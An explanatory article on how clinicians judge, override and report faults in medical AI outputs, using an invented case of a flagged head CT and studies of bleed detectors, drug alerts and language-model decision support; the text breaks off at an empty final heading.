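# When a doctor disagrees with a medical AI: override procedures, fault reporting and accountability

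## The parties, the tools and the kinds of disagreement

Medical AI is software that does part of the work of clinical judgment. It looks for disease on scans, estimates risks, warns about drugs, suggests treatments and drafts notes. Anything it shows or does is its output, and an override is a clinical decision that goes against that output. Some older drug warnings run on fixed rules, and many people would not call them AI, but clinicians override them in much the same way.

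In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old man who takes a blood thinner falls in the kitchen, and an emergency department scans his head at two in the morning. The hospital runs AI software that checks every head CT (computed tomography, which builds cross-sections of the body from X-rays) for bleeding inside the skull. The software flags this scan and moves it to the top of the radiologist's list. The radiologist goes through the images and finds no bleed. The radiologist notices a faintly bright strip along the falx, the fold of tough membrane between the two halves of the brain, but takes it for ordinary thickening.

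The same doubt arises with real scans. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial bleed detector on 2,153 emergency head scans in Geneva. Thickened membrane caused 35 of the software's 101 false alarms, more than any other cause. But many of the bleeds the software missed were thin ones along the same membranes, as were two of the twelve missed by the residents (doctors training in radiology).

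Someone has to decide on treatment within minutes. If the man is bleeding, the emergency doctor will want to stop the blood thinner, perhaps reverse it, and call a neurosurgeon. If he isn't, reversing it exposes him to the risk of clots without any benefit. The hospital, the software's maker and the regulator may or may not hear about the flag over the following weeks. If the man did have a bleed, a lawyer may ask years later why the radiologist rejected a correct warning.

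Most American doctors now use AI in their practice, though most don't use it to help with diagnosis. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and early February. Of those who answered the question, 72% used at least one of 17 listed applications in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered.) The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. It is therefore more common for a doctor to correct an AI's draft than for a radiologist to dispute an AI's flag.

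### What it takes to reject an output

Rejection is easiest to see with an interruptive alert, a warning that opens in the middle of a task. For example, a doctor orders a beta-blocker for a patient with asthma, and an alert opens in the electronic health record, the software clinicians use to read and write patient records and place orders. The doctor can dismiss the alert if it is a soft stop. A hard stop blocks the order until the doctor meets a condition, such as typing a reason. The software can log what the doctor did in either case.

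A radiologist can dismiss a mark that an AI tool has placed on an image without clicking anything. For example, the radiologist may look at a circled spot, decide that it is a blood vessel and leave it out of the report. It is then hard to tell later whether the radiologist rejected the mark or never noticed it.

Disagreement with a risk score is even harder to identify, because the score doesn't recommend a specific action. Suppose the software puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 30% and the nurse does not call a doctor. The nurse may have disagreed with the score, or may have believed it and thought 30% too low to act on. Disagreement is clear only where the hospital has tied an action to a threshold score.

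Worklist order, the sequence in which scans come up for reading, is unusual because the clinician can hardly reject it. By the time the radiologist opens a flagged scan, it has already moved ahead of others, and those patients have waited. A false flag also adds reading time. In one study covered by the *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, the median reading time rose by 1 minute 14 seconds for scans the AI had wrongly flagged.

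The software in the invented case belongs to this group. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, classes it separately as triage and notification software. Under the regulation, as reproduced on FindLaw, such software notifies designated clinicians that an urgent scan is waiting. It does not mark any location in the image or remove any scan from the queue, and the standard of care "remains the default option for all cases". The FDA's product entry confirms that the software passes on nothing else from its image analysis. The radiologist therefore cannot tell whether the strip along the falx or something else triggered the flag, and has to search the whole scan. Other set-ups show more. The program in the Geneva study coloured the suspicious area on a heat map, which a reader could have checked in seconds.

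Clinicians reject treatment advice by ordering something else, often for reasons that were not in the software's data. The patient may be unable to swallow tablets, for example, or may have refused that drug last year. Such a rejection is weak evidence that the advice was bad. Clinicians reject draft notes by editing them, and they usually change only part of the text. The unchanged sentences go into the record as accepted, whether or not anyone read them.

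Another kind of tool is the AI agent, a program that plans and carries out several steps on its own. An agent may already have acted when the clinician first hears of it, so a clinician who disagrees has to try to undo the action. The clinician can cancel a prescription before the pharmacy fills it, but if the patient has swallowed the drug, the clinician can only deal with the effects. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that FDA says is neither guidance nor a change of policy, covers agents. It ranks functions by how independently they act and by how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, highlights some of the paper's examples, in which software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for a confirmed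 strep throat ranks below software that by itself starts the orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke. One proposed test is whether an agent stops for a human before it does something irreversible. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, wants a firmer limit. The policies announced in its *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* treat AI as an assistive tool that should not make decisions autonomously.

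### Who can see and change what

The radiologist's decision affects several other parties. The deployer is the hospital, clinic or practice that puts the AI into use. The manufacturer is the company legally responsible for the AI product. A platform supplier often sits between them, providing the software that delivers the AI's output to the clinician's screen. In radiology this is typically the supplier of the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), the software radiologists use to view scans.

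| Party | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | This patient, this scan, this flag | The decision about this patient |
| Deployer | Flags, reports and later outcomes for all its own patients, if it collects them | Whether to use the tool, on which scans, and any settings open to customers |
| Platform supplier | What users click on its screens | Where the flag appears, and whether there is a button for rejecting or reporting it |
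| Manufacturer | Design, test results, and whatever data and complaints customers send | The AI software and its instructions |
| Regulator | What manufacturers submit, and the reports that reach it | The conditions on which the product may stay on sale |
| Patient | Symptoms, usually the final report, seldom the flag | Consent, a second opinion, a complaint |

No party in the table has full knowledge of both the patient and the product. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October that provider groups are lobbying FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an obvious interest in that conclusion, and their argument is only partly right. A manufacturer knows how its product performed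 in tests across many sites, but the hospital finds out when the man who fell comes back two days later with a headache.

Deployers can also lack facts about their tools that have already been recorded. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three bleed detectors on the same scans in Stockholm and found that two performed much worse than the third. The manufacturers of those two had asked for anonymity, citing commercial confidentiality, so a hospital that owns one of them cannot tell from the study that it does.

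With generative AI, the developer of the foundation model is also involved. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which the manufacturer builds its product. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that FDA expects the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device, whoever supplied the model. FDA is also asking how manufacturers could detect and respond to the developer's updates to the model. After such an update, a drafting tool might start to misstate drug doses even though the manufacturer changed nothing, and the manufacturer may first hear of it from a clinician.

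### Which software counts as a medical device

The route that a complaint takes depends partly on whether the software is legally a medical device. Clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice, falls on both sides of the line. Congress drew the American line in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in the version of 29 January, sets out how the agency reads it. The guidance is not binding. On its reading, decision support escapes device status only if it meets all of these conditions:

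1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It works on medical information of the kind that clinicians exchange about a patient, such as symptoms or a single test result, or on sources such as practice guidelines.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
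4. It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on it.

The bleed detector is a device because it analyses a CT scan and so fails the first condition. An ordinary warning about two drugs that interact can meet all four. Much of the guidance consists of pairs of nearly identical programs, where FDA applies the device rules to only one of the two. FDA does not intend to enforce those rules against software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does if the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Nor will it apply them to a program that turns the radiologist's own findings into a draft report, as long as the radiologist reviews and finalises the draft. If the program takes the findings from the image itself, FDA will oversee it as a device.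 An alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device even if it uses only the patient's record.

Urgency matters here because a clinician in a hurry has no time to review the basis of the advice, and because time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The fourth condition also matters to anyone who designs override procedures, because software escapes device regulation partly on the grounds that a clinician can disagree with it. Where the screen or the workload makes disagreement impractical, that justification is weaker, whatever the product's legal status.

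Clinicians mostly cannot see the line between device and non-device functions. FDA acknowledges that one product may combine both, so a regulated score and an unregulated reminder can appear in the same window. The line is even less clear for generative AI. Covington points out that the August discussion paper does not settle which generative functions are devices. Hospitals therefore should not leave users to work out whether a problem concerns a device. A clinician has the same reason to raise the problem either way, although the manufacturer's and the regulator's duties to act on a report depend on that classification.

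### Four cases, and a fifth that leaves no trace

An output can be right or wrong, and the clinician can accept or reject it. For the man who fell, the combinations come out like this:

| | Radiologist accepts the flag | Radiologist rejects the flag |
|---|---|---|
| There is a bleed | Treatment starts early | The bleed goes untreated until someone finds it |
| There is no bleed | He loses the protection of his blood thinner for nothing | His care goes on as it should, at the price of some reading time |

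The radiologist has to decide whether to override the software without knowing whether it is right. The Geneva counts give some idea of how often it is right when the two disagree. Pedrini and colleagues kept the software's results from the people reading the scans, so the study recorded disagreements but no overrides. If the residents had seen every flag and kept to their own readings, they would have correctly rejected more than 90 false flags and wrongly rejected six true ones.

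Software can also err by failing to flag a finding. In Geneva it missed 53 bleeds, and the residents reported 47 of those. A radiologist who reports a missed bleed is disagreeing with the AI, just like one who rejects a flag. But there is no flag to dismiss, so a system that counts only dismissed flags will not record the disagreement.

The resident and the software both missed the remaining six bleeds. These belong to the fifth case, in which the doctor and the software agree and are both wrong. Accepting a false flag also makes both wrong, but it leaves a flag and a treatment decision on record, and a later scan may well expose the mistake. A missed bleed leaves only an unflagged scan with a clear report, which looks like any other normal scan. The Geneva bleeds were found only because a senior radiologist checked every resident's report.

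Even a careful study can miss errors that doctors and AI share. In a Stockholm study, two radiologists and three algorithms had all called 3,517 of the 3,902 scans negative. Järlevi and colleagues counted these as true negatives without looking at the images again, and reviewed only the other 385. Those 385 included eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed and at least one algorithm had caught. All five readers may also have missed a bleed among the 3,517, and the study could not have found it. A hospital that reviews only the cases where its doctors and AI disagree will miss their shared errors in the same way.

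### Overriding an output and reporting a fault

When clinicians override a medical AI, they make an on-the-spot decision about one patient, on clinical grounds, and are accountable for it as for any other clinical decision. A fault report is a notice to the hospital, the manufacturer or the regulator that the software may not be working properly, and it can wait until the patient is safe.

Many overrides are no reason to file a fault report. Every bleed detector flags some scans that show no bleed, and a radiologist who rejects such a flag may simply have seen an error within the rate the manufacturer disclosed. A doctor who does not prescribe a recommended drug because the patient has refused it has not found a fault either.

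Faults also occur when nobody overrides anything. The flag for a real bleed may arrive 40 minutes late, after the radiologist has read the scan. A risk score may be about right even though the software calculated it from last month's blood test. If the software misses a bleed, the clinician has no flag to reject, yet the manufacturer may need to know about the miss. All of these faults go unreported if the override button is the only way to report a problem. In the American Medical Association's survey, a designated feedback channel for when issues arise was among doctors' top requirements for adopting AI tools.

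A single override can be a response to a recurring fault that no individual clinician can see. One of the anonymous products in Stockholm made 110 false marks, and 85 of them fell on the falx or the nearby venous channels, which are normal anatomy. The radiologist on duty would have quickly dismissed each of those as one more false flag. Only someone who compared the 85 would notice that the software kept mistaking the same structures for blood.

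## Judging whether to reject the output

The software and the radiologist disagree about the man who fell. How much weight the software's flag should get against the radiologist's own reading depends on how often such flags are right, which the usual accuracy figures do not measure directly.

### How often a flag is right

Sensitivity is the share of real bleeds that the software flags. Specificity is the share of bleed-free scans that it leaves unflagged. Both are calculated from scans already known to show a bleed or not. A radiologist looking at a flagged scan doesn't yet know whether it shows a bleed, and needs the share of flagged scans that really do. This is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common bleeds are among the patients as well as on the software.

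Suppose a department scans 1,000 heads, 50 of them with a bleed, and its software has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags are right, or 32%. The software is right about 90% of all scans and wrong about most of the scans it flags, because a tenth of the 950 normal scans is a larger number than nine tenths of the 50 bleeds. If p is the share of scans with a bleed, the general formula is:

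positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Among the 860 unflagged scans, five hide a bleed, or about 0.6%.

Rejecting most flags is therefore correct in this department. A radiologist who rejected all the false flags and one true one would be right in 95 of 96 rejections, but the patient whose bleed was dismissed could die. A radiologist who rejected every flag without looking would be right 68% of the time and would dismiss 45 bleeds.

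Results in real departments can be worse than this. In *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial detector on 844 emergency head scans taken in Denmark in 2021, 63 of which showed a bleed. The software flagged 258 scans and was right about 55 of them, or 21%. It missed eight bleeds, nearly all small. Based on the accuracy figures in the FDA clearance for that version, the hospital would have expected about 56% of flags to be right. The shortfall came mostly from lower specificity, which was 74% in Denmark compared with 94% in the clearance. A newer version has better published figures, so 21% may not describe the current product.

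Published figures also mislead when a larger share of the test scans show bleeds than is usual in practice. Antulov and colleagues point to two earlier studies of the same product in which 52% of the scans showed a bleed. At that rate, 91% of the flags would be correct even with the 90% software from the worked example.

The mixture varies within a single hospital too. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, 9.6% of patients with minor head trauma had a bleed, against 38.4% of those with major trauma. Applied to those groups, the same 90% software gives very different results:

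| Patients | Share with a bleed | Flags that are right | Unflagged scans that hide a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| Minor trauma | 9.6% | 49% | 1.2% |
| Major trauma | 38.4% | 85% | 6.5% |

It isn't obvious which row fits the man who fell. A fall in the kitchen sounds like minor trauma, and the median age of the minor-trauma patients was 81. But *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, puts scans of elderly people after a fall among the groups where 35–37% have a bleed. If he belongs with the minor-trauma patients, the flag is right about half the time. If he belongs with the higher-risk groups, it is right more than four times in five. A department that has recorded how often its own scans show a bleed can use that rate instead.

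The radiologist's own reading changes the odds again. Suppose the radiologist is as accurate as the first-year resident in the Danish study, who caught 95% of the bleeds and correctly cleared 91% of the other scans. In the department with 1,000 scans, this radiologist would reject about 86 of the 95 false flags and two of the 45 true ones, so about one rejected flag in 40 would be a real bleed. Where the software raised no flag and the radiologist also saw nothing, about one scan in 3,000 would contain a bleed. In the minor-trauma group, about one rejected flag in 20 would be a real bleed.

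These calculations assume that the reader's mistakes are independent of the software's, which is not quite true, since thin bleeds are hard for both. Still, they show why a scan with a rejected flag deserves more care than an ordinary normal scan, even though the rejection is usually right. In the Geneva counts given earlier, about 6% of scans with rejected flags did contain a bleed.

### How often clinicians override, and how often they are right

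Radiologists and AI bleed detectors disagree fairly often. In one prospective study covered by the *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, they disagreed on 447 of 9,954 head scans, or about one in 22.

The older evidence on how well clinicians handle such disagreements concerns drug warnings. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 warnings about interacting drugs in American primary care between 2009 and 2011. Clinicians overrode 60% of them. Reviewers checked 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most, and judged 68% appropriate. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined 4,120 warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys or are risky when the kidneys work poorly. Doctors overrode 78% of them, and reviewers judged only 29% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate.

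A high override rate can mean poor warnings or poor decisions, and the rate alone doesn't show which. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* looked at 20 warnings that emergency doctors often overrode and found that only 7.3% of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, so doctors could have been right to reject nearly all of them. The same study found that many doctors who seemed to obey a warning placed the same order again later. It counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override, although a log of clicks would have recorded the warning as accepted.

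Inappropriate overrides hurt patients. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), includes an intensive care study by Wong and colleagues that found 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, against 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Most inappropriate overrides led to no recorded event, and some appropriate ones did lead to an event, so the outcome for one patient is a poor guide to whether the override was reasonable.

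A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can comment on a whole consultation, whereas a drug warning usually concerns a single order. Much of the evidence on how clinicians respond to such comments comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and often work without a doctor at hand. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to a language model, which checks them for mistakes.

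The first version had a mixed record. Penda's own quality team audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 and found actively harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). At that rate, an audit of 100 cases would almost certainly have included several, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of the visits, although the advice nearly always matched local guidelines. But 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations, more than half, ended up in the final notes.

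Penda then rebuilt the tool to use traffic-light colours. Green means no concern, yellow is an optional notice, and red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge but may then disregard. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without this version over 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Independent physicians who didn't know which visits had used the tool rated a sample of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

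The study also tracked how many visits ended with an unresolved red alert. At first the share was 35–40% both among clinicians who could see the alerts and among those for whom the tool ran silently, so seeing the alerts had made very little difference. Penda then sped up the software, coached its clinicians and showed each one how they compared with colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. An unresolved alert doesn't show whether the clinician disagreed with it or never read it.

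Korom and colleagues also report how often the physicians found an error behind each colour, counting visits from both groups:

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colours were informative, but the physicians found no diagnostic error in more than half the visits that ended in red for diagnosis, and they found a treatment error in a third of the green ones. The colour made no difference for the choice of tests. These figures are rough, because two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

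Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later ran a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may help patients a little or not at all. Even so, one officer in Nairobi credits the tool with the discovery of an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed (Michigan Public, 2026).

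Experts in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6%. That figure includes cases where the clinician fully accepted the advice, so it isn't the share of overrides that were wrong, though it suggests that clinicians rejected a good deal of sound advice.

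Even that conclusion calls for caution, because the experts worked from written records. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied two Nigerian clinics where health workers drafted a plan, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician also examined every patient after the health worker did. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. A mistaken alert can look correct to someone reading the notes if they omit the details that would reveal the mistake.

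The Nigerian health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. They have less training than doctors, so the result may not carry over to specialists. But many safety arguments for medical AI depend on a human filtering out bad advice, which these workers mostly failed to do.

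### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Clinic studies seldom establish whether the doctor or the AI was right, but experiments can, because the researchers know the correct answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI answer with cited sources and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

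That average combines two kinds of mistake. On 171 occasions the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the physician switched to the right answer in 110 (64%). On 48 occasions the physician was right and the AI was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 (65%). So physicians made the wrong choice about a third of the time in both situations. Because the AI was right more often than not, physicians rejected good advice more often (61 times) than they accepted bad advice (17 times).

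Over-reliance can be much worse than this. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Users would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong so often, so accuracy may not fall as far in practice.

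Language models have the same effect even on doctors who have been taught about the models' weaknesses. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six invented cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received ChatGPT's unaltered advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The flawed advice lowered diagnostic scores by 14 percentage points and the rate of correct first-choice diagnoses by 18 points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of both groups chose to use it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

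Whether a doctor benefits from changing their mind depends on how good the AI's advice is when the two disagree. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI advice. The advice moved their estimates across a 25% threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those 67 changes were from right to wrong. Time pressure didn't make such changes more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. In the dermatology experiment, by contrast, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

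Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice, which shows up when the AI alone outperforms doctors who have access to it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model scored higher when it worked alone. Later trials had better results. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested AI as a first and as a second opinion, and both arrangements beat conventional resources. A doctor who accepted only the AI's correct advice would have beaten the AI alone, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes in its survey of this work that doctor and AI together were still not clearly better than the AI alone.

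These trials favour the AI, because a written case contains everything needed to solve it. A doctor at a bedside can notice things that nobody typed in. Doctors in clinics may also rely on AI less than experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared notes that doctors wrote with and without a chatbot's report. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and the paper presents this as evidence that doctors had not copied the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would look just as similar if the doctors had largely ignored the assessments.

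### Explanations, confidence ratings and training

It seems reasonable to expect a doctor who can see the AI's reasoning to catch its mistakes. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists and 20 cases. One group worked alone, and the others each received a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses or a step-by-step explanation. Radiologists given step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. Neither the bare diagnosis nor the list produced a significant gain.

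When the AI was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations followed it about 30% of the time, much the same as those who saw only a diagnosis, so the explanations did not help them catch more errors. Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses did much worse. They followed the AI's wrong first choice in 63–80% of cases, perhaps because a list of five looks complete and discourages them from considering others.

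When the diagnosis was right but the step-by-step reasoning contained errors, radiologists followed it 94% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasoning was correct. They seem to have judged the conclusion without checking the steps. Part of the 12-point gain may have come from better advice, since the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only an answer. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong, the advantage of the step-by-step format was no longer significant.

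Citations have a similar weakness. The physicians in the dermatology experiment judged whether the cited sources supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and they thought no source supported it, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and nobody assigned the citations at random, so persuasive citations may have come with harder questions. Still, a source that seems to support the AI's answer does not show that the answer fits the patient. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

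Confidence ratings have better support so far, though from a single trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 physicians on six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was deliberately wrong in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a coloured light and an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians. The trial can't separate the effect of the test figure from that of the light. Half of the advice was also wrong, and a doctor who sees a warning light once a month may treat it differently from one who sees it in every second case.

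The rating in that trial came from other models, which makes it a kind of second opinion. The trial doesn't show that a product's own confidence score would work as well. A confidence percentage is useful only if outputs rated 80% are right about 80% of the time in the hospital that uses the tool.

The Pakistani physicians followed bad advice despite 20 hours of training. The training may still have helped, since there was no untrained group to compare them with. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, because all 60 of its physicians were trained. A short lecture is probably not enough. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a short lecture on what AI can and cannot do before working with a chatbot, but they did not reliably tell its helpful influence from its harmful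 influence.

Another common proposal is that clinicians should form an opinion before they look at the AI's. The dermatology physicians did so and gained 12 points, but they still abandoned correct answers. Everett and colleagues found benefits whether doctors saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions helped only if they came before the doctor had settled on an idea. The evidence doesn't favour one order. With triage software, clinicians can seldom form an opinion first, because the flag is usually the reason they opened the scan.

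### Four checks before rejecting an output

No trial has tested a complete checklist for overrides, but the evidence supports four questions that a clinician can go through in a minute or two.

The clinician should first ask whether the patient is one the tool was built for. In the Danish study, brain tumours and scars from surgery accounted for 24 of the 203 false flags, and thickened membranes for another 71. A radiologist who knows the patient had brain surgery last year has a specific reason to discount the flag. The tool's design also limits what a clinician can infer from a missing flag. The Danish software's stated lower limit was a bleed of 0.4 millilitres, so a missing flag is weak evidence that there is no smaller bleed.

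A tool's output is also less reliable when its input is poor. Antulov and colleagues excluded 36 of 880 scans because the patient had moved, metal had spoiled the image or the scan was incomplete. Their accuracy figures therefore don't cover such scans, which are likely when a confused patient is scanned in the middle of the night. With text-based tools, the usual problem is missing or late notes. Some Penda clinicians wrote up their visits afterwards, so the software commented on an incomplete record, or its advice arrived after the patient had collected the medicine.

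The best reason for an override is that the clinician has information the software didn't have, because this adds evidence. If an earlier scan shows the same bright strip along the falx, unchanged for two years, the radiologist can reject the flag with some confidence. If the radiologist has only looked at the same images and come to a different view, either the radiologist or the software could be wrong. Extra information has limits, though. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians', so missing facts did not explain most of what was wrong with the advice.

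Finally, the clinician has to compare the harms of the two errors. An action is worth taking when the chance of a bleed is greater than C ÷ (C + B), where C is the harm the action does if there is no bleed and B is the harm it prevents if there is one. If leaving a bleed untreated is 100 times as bad as wasting a few minutes of a second reader's time on a normal scan, a second reading is worthwhile whenever the chance of a bleed is above about 1%. Reversing the blood thinner is more serious. If doing it needlessly is a fifth as bad as leaving a bleed untreated, the chance should be above about 17%. These ratios are only illustrations, and a hospital would have to set its own.

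The earlier calculation gave a chance of about 5% that a patient with minor trauma has a bleed when the radiologist rejects the software's flag. The chance is probably higher for the man who fell, because the radiologist has seen a bright strip in a place where thin bleeds are easy to miss. A chance of 5% or somewhat more is too low to justify reversing his blood thinner but far too high to clear the scan. The radiologist should look for an earlier scan, ask a colleague to read this one, and tell the emergency doctor that the radiologist's reading disagrees with the software's, so that the man stays under observation and has a repeat scan if there is still doubt.

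## Designing the override step

The radiologist has decided not to accept the flag on the man who fell, but also not to clear the scan. A screen with only Accept and Dismiss buttons can't record that decision. The radiologist would press Dismiss, and the log would show a rejected flag but not the radiologist's doubt.

### What appears with the output

A clinician who doubts an output needs facts to check it against, preferably on the same screen. For written advice, the American Medical Association (AMA) commits in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* to promoting enough transparency for sound decisions. For some tools, that may mean providing a grade for the medical evidence and the sources of the data. For a tool that reads images, the most useful fact is often where it tends to go wrong. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Practical guidance to Post-market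 surveillance of Artificial Intelligence tools*, a draft for British hospitals, asks vendors for a "model card", a short specification of the tool. The card should list which patients and scans the tool suits, what it looks for and where it is prone to error. The draft's example of a weak spot is nodules next to the mediastinum, the central compartment of the chest.

For the bleed detector, the matching line might read "false flags and missed bleeds are both common along the falx". A radiologist working at two in the morning will find that line more useful beside the flag than in a training folder. It has to mention both errors, because a radiologist who read only about false flags would dismiss the flag too easily. Adding a long explanation is riskier, since the radiologists in the experiment described earlier followed wrong diagnoses just as often when they could read the reasoning.

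The screen should also show whether the software analysed the scan. The Royal College's draft includes an anonymised case from an emergency department where an AI tool moved abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The tool was not approved for children, so it left the scan of a child with a bleed where it was, on a list that mixed children with adults. The radiographer who took the scan had noticed the abnormality but assumed the tool would move the scan up, and the report came several hours late. On a list that displays only flags, an unanalysed scan looks the same as one the software has analysed and not flagged. A status line such as "not analysed: patient under 18" would distinguish the two. The department chose a cruder fix and now moves every child's head scan to the top.

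### Reading first or seeing the AI first

A designer can let the clinician see the output from the start or hold it back until the clinician has entered a first opinion. The trials described earlier don't show that either order is more accurate, so the choice depends on what the tool is for.

If the tool's job is to catch what a reader misses, there is a good case for hiding its output until the clinician has recorded an opinion. The hospital then has a first opinion that the AI did not influence, and can see when the clinician changed it. When the output is visible from the start, some of the recorded agreement comes from the AI's influence, and nobody can tell how much. The drawback is that a second look at every case takes time, and clinicians in a hurry may enter a careless first opinion just to reveal the output. Whether a radiologist reads the case before or after seeing the output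 can also affect how jurors judge a radiologist who missed something.

If a tool is meant to save time, as with the flag on the man's scan, delaying its output defeats the purpose. When the product also marks the suspicious area, the software can move the scan up the queue immediately but hide the coloured mark until the radiologist has recorded a first reading. The radiologist should be able to reveal the mark early with one click, which the software logs.

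### The choices on offer

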